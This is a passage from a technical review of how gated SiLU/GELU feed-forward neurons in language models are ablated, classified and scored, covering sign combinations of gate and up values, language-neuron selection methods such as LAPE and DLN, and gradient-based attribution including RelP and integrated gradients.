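The clamp doesn't isolate the effect of depth either, because it removes up to three things at once. It removes the differences between negative values and the neuron's average negative contribution, which later layers may have adapted to during training. In a gated model, it also stops a negative gate activation from passing on a fraction of the up value with its sign reversed.

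A better test would replace every negative gate activation with the neuron's average negative gate activation. The neuron would still pass on the up value and keep its average contribution, losing only the differences in depth. If this harmed grammar as much as the clamp does, that would be strong evidence that models use the depth of negative activations. Kong and colleagues' variants don't include this test, so the best evidence about depth is still the example of neuron 5176 and the negative-negative pairs in Pythia.

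### Is zero a neuron's off state?

The clamp and zero ablation both treat zero as a neuron's off value. In a SiLU or GELU network, zero is still the only value at which a neuron adds nothing, but it often isn't the neuron's usual value on text where the neuron would be counted as inactive.

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal and colleagues argue that setting neurons to zero is a poor way to deactivate them, because setting them to a low percentile of their activations does more harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English and tested them in other languages. During testing, they fixed each of the test language's neurons at one value for every token. The values included zero and the neuron's 10th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language.

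The clearest differences were on XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, for neurons chosen by LAPE and by the researchers' own 90th-percentile rule.

| Model and language | No change | LAPE, zero | LAPE, 10th percentile | 90th-percentile rule, zero | 90th-percentile rule, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
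| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 | 38 | 31 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 | 55 | 50 |
| Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 11 | 39 | 0 |
| Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 36 | 33 | 0 |
| Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 24 | 48 | 0 |

The table's results for LAPE's neurons contradict the claim that setting neurons to zero does little harm. Zeroing them cut the average score from 43 to 23, and setting them to the 10th percentile cut it to 25. Zeroing did more harm in three of the six cases, and the 10th percentile did much more harm only for Vietnamese in Llama. The two did equal harm for Chinese in Llama and also tied there at 63.2 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so the match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

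The claim holds only for the neurons selected by the 90th-percentile rule. Setting those neurons to zero left the average score almost unchanged at 42.5, while setting them to the 10th percentile cut it to 19.5 and reduced Nemo's score to zero in all three languages. But that rule, taken literally, gives every neuron the same score, so the neurons it selected may be close to arbitrary. If so, these results mainly show that holding arbitrary neurons at a low value can severely damage a model's performance, while setting them to zero has little effect.

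The 10th percentile is an odd choice of off state under SiLU, because the lowest activations come from the bottom of the function's dip below zero. Fixing a neuron at a low percentile can therefore hold it near its most negative output on every token, and the effects of many neurons can add up.

The amount of harm is also a poor test of whether a neuron is off. If a task doesn't depend on a neuron, switching it off properly should do no harm. A replacement value that does more damage may be adding a misleading signal.

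Mondal and colleagues also point out that setting neurons to zero raised perplexity considerably without a matching fall in task accuracy. This is true of XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Average accuracy was 74.8% with LAPE's neurons unchanged, 74.0% with them set to zero and 73.3% with them set to the 10th percentile. But perplexity depends on every token, while XNLI requires only a choice between three labels. A model can get noticeably worse at predicting text in a language and still choose the right label, so the small loss on XNLI doesn't mean that setting the neurons to zero failed to switch them off.

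## Gated neurons have two signs and two places to measure them

In a gated layer, a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream when the gated product $z$ is positive and subtracts it when $z$ is negative. Since $z$ is the gate activation $a$ times the up value $u$, the sign of $a$ alone doesn't determine which happens. The table compares two neurons with SiLU gates and output vectors of equal length.

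| | $g$ | $u$ | $a$ | $z$ | In a count of positive gate activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | inactive |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.06 | active |

The first neuron adds 13 times as much to the residual stream as the second, yet only the second counts as active.

### The four sign combinations

Both $g$ and $u$ can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. In the next table, their sizes stay at 1 and 3 and only the signs change.

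| $g$ | $u$ | $a$ | $z$ | Effect on the residual stream | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 2.19 | adds the output vector | active |
| 1 | −3 | 0.73 | −2.19 | subtracts it | active |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts it | inactive |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds it | inactive |

When its gate is positive, a neuron whose output vector promotes "again" makes that token more likely if $u$ is positive and less likely if $u$ is negative. A count of positive gate activations includes both cases. In the ReLU models that Voita and colleagues studied, the output vector alone showed which tokens an active neuron promoted. In a gated model, a researcher also needs the sign of $u$.

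A negative gate reverses and weakens the effect of the up value. For a given $|g|$, SiLU's positive output is $e^{|g|}$ times the size of its negative output. That ratio is 1.6 when $|g|$ is 0.5, 2.7 when it is 1, and 55 when it is 4. So a neuron with a negative gate contributes most when $g$ is moderately negative and $u$ is large.

The sign of $z$ is partly a matter of convention. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both the up weights and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversal does flip the signs of $u$ and $z$, so a positive $z$ has no common meaning across neurons. Within one neuron, the sign of $z$ still separates tokens where the neuron adds its output vector from tokens where it subtracts it. The sign of $g$ isn't arbitrary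 in this way, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope because older tools for browsing neurons don't separate the four sign combinations of a gated neuron. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, a little over 20 million tokens, from Dolma, the data used to train it. For each neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of $g$, $a$, $u$ and $z$, with the texts where the extreme values occurred. Dolma is almost entirely English and computer code, so these records can't show whether the combinations differ between languages.

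Their main example is neuron 31.9634, in the model's final layer. Its output vector promotes "again" and a few similar tokens, while its gate weights and up weights both point away from "again". Since the two sets of input weights are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected $g$ and $u$ to usually have the same sign, which would make $z$ positive. Instead, $g$ was positive and $u$ negative on 67.7% of tokens.

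The examples for the four combinations were very different:

- **$g$ positive, $u$ negative:** the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The neuron subtracts its output vector, which makes "again" less likely.
- **Both positive:** there is no obvious pattern. The strongest example is on "door", before "often", and the next strongest is on the end of "volcanoes", before "body".
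- **$g$ negative, $u$ positive:** there is no obvious pattern here either.
- **Both negative:** "again" is often the next token or a plausible one, for instance after "once". This combination occurs on 17.3% of tokens.

In the last case, the residual stream already contains some of the "again" direction. Both sets of input weights point away from that direction, so $g$ and $u$ are negative. SiLU turns the mildly negative $g$ into a small negative gate activation. Multiplying this by the negative $u$ gives a positive product, and the neuron adds more of the "again" direction. In a ReLU-gated layer, the neuron would add nothing because the gate activation would be zero.

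A list of the neuron's largest activations would miss this pattern. The gated product ranges from −5.12 to 3.48 over all the texts, but never exceeds 1.58 when the gate and up values are both negative. A SiLU gate can't go below −0.28, so reaching 1.58 requires an up value of about −5.7 or lower. A count of positive gate activations would also miss the pattern, because it would record the neuron as active on more than two thirds of tokens but inactive on every token where it reinforces "again" this way.

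In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze described the same neuron with the signs of its up weights and output vector reversed. In that description, the "again" cases have a negative $g$, a positive $u$ and a negative product. The neuron's effect is the same in both descriptions, but a researcher looking for "again" among positive products would find it in only one of them.

This is a clear example of a SiLU gate's negative values having a specific use. But Gerstner and Schütze deliberately chose a neuron whose output vector was easy to interpret, so it may not be typical. They also relied on its weights and on example texts, which don't show how much the neuron changes the model's predictions.

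### Classifying neurons by their weights

Researchers can also predict some of a neuron's behaviour from its weights, without running any text through the model. Gerstner and Schütze compare the gate weights, the up weights and the output vector using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They then sort neurons into six classes using a cutoff of 0.5.

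| Up weights and output vector | Gate weights aligned with the output vector | Gate weights not aligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| same direction (above 0.5) | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| opposite directions (below −0.5) | depletion | conditional depletion |
| neither | proportional change | orthogonal output |

For the gate weights, "aligned" means a similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign is arbitrary because negating both the up weights and the output vector flips it without changing what the neuron does.

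An enrichment neuron strengthens a direction that it detects in the residual stream, and a depletion neuron weakens one. If the direction represents "review" as the next token, an enrichment neuron makes "review" more likely and a depletion neuron makes it less likely. The conditional versions do this only when the gate weights detect something else, such as a context where a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate and adds or subtracts "review" depending on whether $u$ indicates that a verb is coming. An orthogonal output neuron adds a direction that neither set of input weights detects.

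Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 gated models. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons were in the first five classes, and the share reached 50% in some early-middle layers. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median similarity between a neuron's up weights and its output vector was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers.

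In most neurons, the gate weights and up weights are nearly at right angles to each other, but they can still detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). If a neuron has these two vectors as its input weights, $g$ and $u$ are both positive in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a single input vector gives a positive value in half of it. The neuron can therefore detect the concept more precisely. The product of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ and $u$ is also positive in the opposite quarter, where $g$ and $u$ are both negative, but SiLU keeps it small there.

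These classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is positive. A negative gate reverses the effect of $u$, so a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the direction it normally strengthens. Neuron 31.9634 is classed as a depletion neuron based on its weights, but it strengthens "again" when both of its signs are negative.

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) raises the same problem for weight-based readings of gated layers. In the largest of the ungated GELU models they trained, 83% of neurons had output vectors that pointed against the input direction they responded to, compared with half before training. There, the weights alone gave the right sign for nearly every neuron. In a gated layer, a small change in $u$ changes $z$ by $a$ times as much, so a gate that is negative on average reverses the neuron's average response to its up weights. A classification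 based on weights can then fail to match what the neuron usually does.

How often a neuron's gate is negative depends on the neuron's class. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between the similarity of a neuron's up weights to its output vector and the share of tokens on which $g$ is positive. Neurons that look like enrichment neurons therefore tend to have negative gates more often than those that look like depletion neurons, so the class label describes a smaller share of tokens for enrichment neurons.

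The correlation could also bias how LAPE selects neurons. LAPE requires an activation rate above about one half in at least one language, which neurons with mostly positive gates reach more easily. If the correlation holds in the multilingual models where researchers use LAPE, the threshold would favour neurons that weaken what they detect, regardless of how specific they are to a language.

### What happens to activation rates at the product

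LAPE and most related methods measure the gate activation, but they could apply the same formulas to the product. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the two sites. About 25% of gate activations are positive in Llama 3.1 8B, and 29% in SmolLM3. The share of positive products is within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer of both models.

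Multiplying by $u$ can erase a difference in activation rate between languages. The French neuron from the LAPE example had a positive gate on 80% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of three other languages. Suppose its up value is positive half the time, regardless of the language or the gate's sign. The product is then positive on half of the tokens in every language, because $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5$ and $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5$ both equal 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.61 to its maximum of 1.39 nats.

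Even an up value that is positive 70% of the time wouldn't help much. The product would be positive on 62% of French tokens and 32% of others, with an entropy of 1.34.

The sizes of the products would still distinguish French. The gate lets much more of the up value through on most French tokens, so French products would be spread widely on both sides of zero, while products in the other languages would mostly be close to zero. DLN can detect this difference because it compares whole distributions. The average absolute product, which Siam and colleagues used to decide which neurons to delete, could also detect it.

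The 50% average is weaker evidence for this flattening than it looks. Every gated neuron has an equivalent version with the opposite sign of $z$, and nothing in training favors either version, so a layer's average should be near 50% even if individual neurons are far from it. For example, neuron 31.9634's product is positive on at most a third of tokens.

But the averages are so close to 50% that most neurons' rates are probably close to 50% too. If a typical neuron's rate were 20 percentage points from 50%, above or below at random, the average over a layer's 14,336 neurons would typically be about 0.17 points off. In Llama 3.1 8B, no layer's average is off by more than about 0.1 points.

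Intervening on neurons selected at the product gives more direct evidence. The researchers selected neurons at one site, then replaced either their gate activations or their products with the averages from other languages. The table shows selectivity on Wikipedia text, calculated as the damage to the target language divided by the damage to the others.

| Model | Selected at | Replaced at | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | DLN |
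|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | gate | gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | product | gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | product | product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | gate | gate | 28.2 | 89.5 | 296.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | product | gate | 7.4 | 8.8 | 187.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | product | product | 5.3 | 9.2 | 57.4 |

Selecting neurons at the product instead of the gate reduced selectivity by 74–90% for the two entropy-based methods and by 29–37% for DLN. On FLORES, the collection of translated sentences, the reductions were 77–94% and 41–50%. So counting positive values is a poor way to choose language neurons at the product. DLN works much better there, but the neurons it selects at the gate are still more selective.

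Some of the loss may come from the test, because the researchers replaced the gate activation even in neurons they had selected at the product. Neurons selected at the gate had no such mismatch between selection and test. Zero ablation would be a fairer test because it has the same effect at either site.

Replacing the product as well lowered selectivity further in most cases. The researchers attribute this to the smaller differences between languages at the product. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median neuron's language averages spread over 0.018 at the product and 0.077 at the gate, so replacing one average with another changes the product less. Positive and negative products also tend to cancel in the average, so replacing a product with its average is often close to setting it to zero. Setting values to zero had also been a much weaker test of DLN's neurons at the gate.

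This extra loss was much larger for DLN than for any other method, although the researchers describe it as uniform across methods. DLN's selectivity fell by 50% in Llama and 69% in SmolLM3, compared with 13% and 28% for LAPE. With both steps at the product, DLN was still about 25 times as selective as LAPE in Llama and 11 times in SmolLM3.

### Choosing between the gate and the product

The gate has practical advantages for selecting neurons. Its sign has the same meaning in every neuron, and zero is where SiLU switches from preserving the up value's sign to reversing it. Languages also differ more at the gate. These advantages are decisive for a method that counts positive values. On Wikipedia text, LAPE was roughly four to five times as selective with gate activations as with products.

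A less convincing reason is that gate activations are usually positive. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) break a neuron's weights into directions that each correspond to a small set of tokens. On the input side, they analyse the gate weights and not the up weights because the gate activation is "mostly positive", which simplifies the analysis. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For the base model, the distribution-aware paper reports positive gate activations on only about a fifth of tokens in the layers it covers. Large gate activations are almost always positive, so the simplification is reasonable for a neuron's strongest responses, but not for its behaviour on most tokens.

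The argument for measuring the product is that it determines both the size and the sign of the neuron's contribution, while the gate activation alone gives neither. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the product to find neurons in gated models and sets it to zero to ablate them. But it averages each neuron's value over the tokens of a text, so positive and negative products can cancel.

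Treating the two signs of the product as separate features avoids that problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, do this by treating every gated neuron as two features, one that adds the output vector and one that subtracts it. When $g$ is large and positive, SiLU($g$) is close to $g$, so the product is approximately:

$$z \approx g u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

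The product is therefore large and positive when $u+g$ is large, and large and negative when $u-g$ is very negative. Each feature responds to a single direction in the input. The first feature's direction is the sum of the gate and up weights, and the second's is the gate weights minus the up weights.

There is good evidence that the two signs have different functions. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a large transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, neurons that had matching features had a median of two each, generally one for each sign. The transcoder was not instructed to split neurons by sign, so this result supports recording positive and negative products separately.

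They also kept only the largest products, positive or negative, at each token. This changed the model's predictions a great deal, but after they trained a linear correction to the layer's output, the predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders. The strongest products were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but products sampled from a neuron's whole range were harder. The signed product therefore works well for analysing strong activations.

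It works less well for weaker ones. The approximation applies only when the gate is well above zero, so it describes only two of the four sign combinations. Splitting by the sign of $z$ also groups tokens where $g$ and $u$ are both positive with tokens where both are negative. In neuron 31.9634, this would mix the "again" cases with larger activations that have no obvious pattern.

Recording $g$ and $u$ together keeps all four sign combinations and lets a researcher calculate both the gate activation and the product. The computing time is manageable for a single model. GLUScope's records for OLMo-7B took about five days on one data-centre graphics card, and Gerstner and Schütze think more efficient code could reduce that. But a complete record of $g$ and $u$ doesn't show whether later layers use what the neuron adds. Testing this requires an intervention or a gradient, and the simplest gradient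 score, activation times gradient, has the same value at the gate activation and the product.

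## How gradient and attribution scores measure a neuron's contribution

Attribution scores estimate how much a neuron changed a chosen output, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They use the gradient, which is the derivative of that output with respect to each neuron's value. If the derivative is 2, raising the neuron's value by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02, including the effects through all later layers. One backward pass, the computation used in training to find how each weight affects the error, gives the derivatives for all neurons at all tokens.

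### Activation times gradient

Zero ablation measures a neuron's contribution directly, as the output with the neuron minus the output without it. Let $n$ be the neuron's value at one token and $M(n)$ the output. Activation times gradient estimates the contribution $M(n) - M(0)$ in three steps:

1. Approximate the output by a straight line around the neuron's actual value: $M(n') \approx M(n) + (n' - n)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}$.
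2. Set the new value $n'$ to zero: $M(0) \approx M(n) - n\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}$.
3. Rearrange to get the contribution:

$$M(n) - M(0) \approx n\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}$$

This is a first-order estimate, so it ignores any curve in the output's response. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same product for a network's input features, to explain its predictions. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) uses it to decide which units to delete from image classifiers. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* uses it to find culture neurons, with the probability of the correct answer as the output.

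The estimate saves a lot of computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron values on a 1,024-token prompt. Ablating them one at a time would take a forward pass for each, while the gradient method takes one forward pass and one backward pass for all of them.

The table applies the score to four neurons in an ungated SiLU layer.

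| Activation | Derivative of the output | Score | In a count of positive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | active |
| −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | inactive |
| −0.2 | −2 | 0.4 | inactive |
| −0.01 | 2 | −0.02 | inactive |

The first neuron is strongly active, but what it adds has no effect on later layers, so it scores zero. The second and third have the same negative activation but opposite effects on the output. The fourth has the same derivative as the second but a much smaller activation, so its score is proportionally smaller. A count of positive activations would rank the first neuron highest and the other three equally.

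The score also doesn't depend on the arbitrary sign of a gated product. Reversing the sign of $z$ also reverses the sign of the derivative, so their product stays the same. A positive score therefore means, for every neuron, that the neuron raised the output.

### Four places to measure a gated neuron

A gated neuron has four values that could stand in for $n$: the pre-activation $g$, the gate activation $a$, the up value $u$ and the gated product $z = a \times u$. If $D$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $z$, the chain rule gives these scores:

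$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{at } z:&\quad z \times D\\
\text{at } a:&\quad a \times (uD) = zD\\
\text{at } u:&\quad u \times (aD) = zD\\
\text{at } g:&\quad g \times \text{SiLU}'(g)\,uD
\end{aligned}
$$

The first three are identical. The score at $g$ is different because it includes the slope of SiLU.

The neuron with $g = -1$ and $u = -3$ adds to the residual stream although its gate counts as inactive. Its gated product is 0.807, so if $D = 2$, the score at $a$, $u$ or $z$ is about 1.61. The slope of SiLU at −1 is only 0.072, so the score at $g$ is $-1 \times 0.072 \times -3 \times 2$, or about 0.43.

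All four scores estimate the effect of the same ablation, since setting any of the four values to zero makes $z$ zero. The score at $g$ differs from the others because it approximates SiLU by a straight line, which introduces an error. It equals each of the other scores multiplied by $1 + g\,\sigma(-g)$. The next table keeps $u = -3$ and $D = 2$ and varies the gate.

| $g$ | $a$ | Score at $a$, $u$ or $z$ | Score at $g$ |
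|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −4.39 | −5.57 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| −1.28 | −0.28 | 1.67 | about 0 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 0.43 | −1.26 |

At SiLU's minimum, near $g = -1.28$, the curve is flat, so the score at $g$ is zero even though the gate activation is at its most negative and the neuron still writes to the residual stream. For $g$ below this point, the score at $g$ has the wrong sign. For positive $g$, the score is too large in magnitude, by at most about 28%.

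A gradient score at $g$ is wrong mainly for neurons with negative gates, which counting positive activations already leaves out. Yamamoto and colleagues object to counting because, they argue, negative activations carry information, but they describe their feed-forward neurons as belonging to the gate projection. If that description is literal, they compute their score at $g$, where it would misjudge many of the negative activations they wanted to include. Measuring at $z$ would avoid the problem without extra computation.

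### RelP and the frozen sigmoid

Another way to remove the discrepancy is to change the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted their method, relevance patching, from an older technique that divides a network's output among its parts layer by layer. The model makes its prediction as usual, but the backward pass treats some factors as constants:

$$\text{RelP}(n) = (n - n_0)\,\frac{\partial M_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial n}$$

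Here $n_0$ is the baseline, zero in the simplest version. The frozen factors include the sigmoid in SiLU, the corresponding factor $\Phi(g)$ in GELU, the attention weights, and the divisor that rescales the residual stream before each layer.

Freezing the sigmoid means treating $\sigma(g)$ in $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$ as a constant. The slope is then $\sigma(g)$ instead of $\text{SiLU}'(g)$, and the score at $g$ becomes $g\,\sigma(g)\,uD$, which equals the score at $a$ because $a = g\,\sigma(g)$. For the neuron with $g = -1$, the slope rises from 0.072 to 0.269 and the score from 0.43 to 1.61.

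On a graph of SiLU, the ordinary gradient is the slope of the tangent at $g$, while RelP uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the curve at $g$. That line gives the exact change in SiLU when $g$ moves to zero. DeepLIFT, an earlier attribution method described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also divides the change in a nonlinearity's output by the change in its input.

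RelP also has a half rule for multiplications. It splits the neuron's contribution at $z$, which is 1.61, equally between the gate and the up value, so each receives 0.81. Without the rule, each would receive the full 1.61, for a total of 3.23. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the half rule keeps the total constant as the scores pass back through a gated layer. Otherwise the total would double at every gated layer on a path, and a path through three of them would be counted eight times.

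Under the half rule, the score of 0.81 at $a$, $u$ or $g$ is a share of the credit, and the equal split is a convention. The score no longer estimates the effect of an ablation, because setting any one of them to zero removes the whole contribution of 1.61. The score at $z$, where Arora and colleagues measure their neurons, still estimates the full contribution, provided the frozen backward pass is accurate for the later layers.

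Freezing the sigmoid gives an exact result only when the baseline is zero. Suppose $g$ is −0.5 on one input and −3 on a contrasting input. SiLU gives −0.189 and −0.142, a difference of −0.047. The frozen slope at −0.5 is 0.378, so RelP would estimate the difference as $2.5 \times 0.378 \approx 0.94$, which is far too large and has the wrong sign. Measuring at $z$ avoids this error for the neuron itself, but RelP makes the same approximation for the gates of later layers.

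Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raised a more general objection to the family of methods that RelP comes from. These methods can assign different scores to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Ordinary gradients don't have this problem. RelP's scores depend on whether the researcher freezes $\sigma(g)$ or $g$, and the mathematics of SiLU doesn't settle which to choose. The best justification for freezing $\sigma(g)$ is that it gives the right answer for an ablation to zero.

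### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient also fails when the output has stopped responding to further increases. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

If a function rises from 0 to 1 as the activation $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, its slope at $x = 2$ is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

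Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the actual value. For a neuron with baseline $n_0$, the score is:

$$\text{IG}(n) = (n - n_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\Big|_{\,n_0 + \alpha(n - n_0)}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

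A computer can evaluate the gradient only at a limited number of points. With 16 equally spaced points ending at $x = 2$, seven fall where the slope is 1. If the software treats the slope at the corner as zero, the score is $2 \times 7/16$, or 0.875. Sundararajan and colleagues say 20 to 300 evaluations are usually enough, so the method takes much more computation than one backward pass.

When several values move from their baselines together, their scores add up to the total change in the output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If only one neuron's value is moved and the rest of the model is free to respond, that neuron's score is therefore exactly $M(n) - M(n_0)$. A researcher could get the same number with less compute by replacing the neuron's value once and running the model again.

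Integrated gradients save time only when many neurons, such as a whole layer, move together, because each backward pass then contributes to all of their scores. But each neuron's score is then its share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients give $a$, $u$ and $z$ the same score, because shrinking $a$ or $u$ by some factor shrinks $z$ by the same factor. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) chose to measure $u$ because doing so identified better neurons than measuring $a$ in their tests. This difference probably comes from the implementation rather than the formula.

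Other versions vary the model's input instead of the neuron's value. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced conductance, which measures how much of the change in the output passes through a hidden neuron as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that a simpler calculation also gives conductance. It multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in the neuron's value at each step along the path and adds up the results.

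Arora and colleagues point out that a popular variant averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. This approximates conductance well only if the neuron changes at a steady rate, which SiLU makes less likely. If $g$ rises steadily from −4 to −0.156, the gate activation falls from −0.07 to −0.28 and then returns to −0.07. The total change is zero, so the variant's score at $a$ is zero, while conductance can be positive or negative. Swapping the gate activation between the two inputs would change nothing, so here the variant estimates the intervention's effect better, even though it approximates conductance less closely.

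### Zero, mean and contrasting baselines

Activation times gradient always compares a neuron's activation with zero. A neuron whose activation is already zero therefore scores zero, even if activating it would change the output greatly.

Suppose a ReLU neuron is at 0 on English text and averages 0.7 on other languages, and that the derivative of the probability of the correct English word with respect to its activation is −0.2. Activation times gradient gives $0 \times -0.2 = 0$. Zero ablation and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would also give 0. If the baseline is the neuron's average on other languages, the score is $(0 - 0.7) \times -0.2 = 0.14$. The positive score indicates that having the neuron at 0 rather than 0.7 helped the model predict English. Most of DLN's English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B follow a similar pattern.

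The general form of the score replaces zero with a baseline $n_0$:

$$\text{score} = (n - n_0)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}$$

The baseline can be the neuron's mean over some reference text or its value on a contrasting input. With a contrasting input, the method is called attribution patching. It estimates the effect of activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on one input and replaces a neuron's value with its value on the other. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching and report the output after the replacement minus the output before it, so their scores have the opposite sign to the formula above.

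A better baseline helps only if the score is computed at the right point in the neuron. A silent ReLU neuron has zero slope at $g$, so a score computed there is zero whatever the baseline. In a gated layer, the derivative with respect to $u$ is $aD$, which is close to zero when the gate is closed, so the baseline has to apply to the gate activation or the gated product.

Those two sites no longer give the same score when the baseline isn't zero. For example, the earlier neuron with $g = -1$, $u = -3$ and $D = 2$ might have $g = 1$ and $u = 2$ on a contrasting input.

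| Measured at | Actual value | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.81 | 1.46 | −1.31 |
| $a$ | −0.27 | 0.73 | 6.00 |
| $u$ | −3 | 2 | 2.69 |

These scores estimate the effects of different interventions. Replacing $z$ swaps the neuron's whole contribution for its contribution on the other input. Replacing $a$ opens the gate but keeps the up value of −3, a combination that occurs on neither input. The score at $z$ is the relevant one for a neuron's total contribution.

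Contrasting inputs need to match closely. Arora and colleagues use pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in the subject's number, and the model has to choose between "are" and "is". Ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs, so they also test their method with a zero baseline. In comparisons between languages, translations usually differ in length and word order, which makes it hard to pair their tokens, so an average over other languages is often a more practical baseline.

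Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. A zero baseline works for measuring what a neuron adds to the residual stream, but a researcher who wants to know why a model continued in French instead of English needs a baseline that reflects English text.

### How negative contributions get lost again

A negative score means that a neuron lowered the output. A neuron with a negative activation can still have a positive score, because a negative activation multiplied by a negative derivative is positive. Some selection methods compute signed scores and then discard the negative ones, which removes neurons that lowered the output for the chosen answer.

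Neurons with negative gradients may be about as common as neurons with positive ones. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in seven language models and recorded how the probability of the correct answer to a factual question changed. Between 49% and 52% of neurons in each model had a positive gradient, meaning that raising the activation made the correct answer more likely.

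In gated models, this balance is partly a matter of convention, because the signs of $u$ and $z$ are arbitrary. The reported signs are also somewhat ambiguous. NeurGrad, a fast method for estimating these gradients, multiplies the ordinary gradient by the sign of the activation, although the ordinary gradient should already be correct for a small shift. The need for this correction suggests that the experiments may have made negative activations more negative instead of raising them. If so, the result would mean that about half of neurons contribute negatively to the correct answer, which is even more relevant to neuron selection.

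Yamamoto and colleagues lose negative scores when they combine a neuron's scores across tokens. They take the maximum score over all tokens in a prompt, because cultural content may appear in only a few of them. A neuron with scores of 0.1, −3 and −2 therefore gets 0.1, the same as a neuron with scores of 0.1, 0 and 0. The first neuron strongly lowers the probability of the correct answer, but its final score doesn't reflect this.

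Adding the scores over tokens would give −4.9 for the first neuron. This sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of ablating the neuron at every token, which is the usual way researchers test a neuron. But positive and negative scores can cancel in a sum. Keeping the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign, would preserve a strong effect at a single token, whether positive or negative.

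A cutoff can cause the same loss. In a study of how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names state capitals, Arora and colleagues keep only neurons whose score is at least 0.5% of the output they are explaining, so every neuron with a negative score drops out. Chen and colleagues keep only neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) rank neurons from the most positive score down to find neurons that support the correct verb form.

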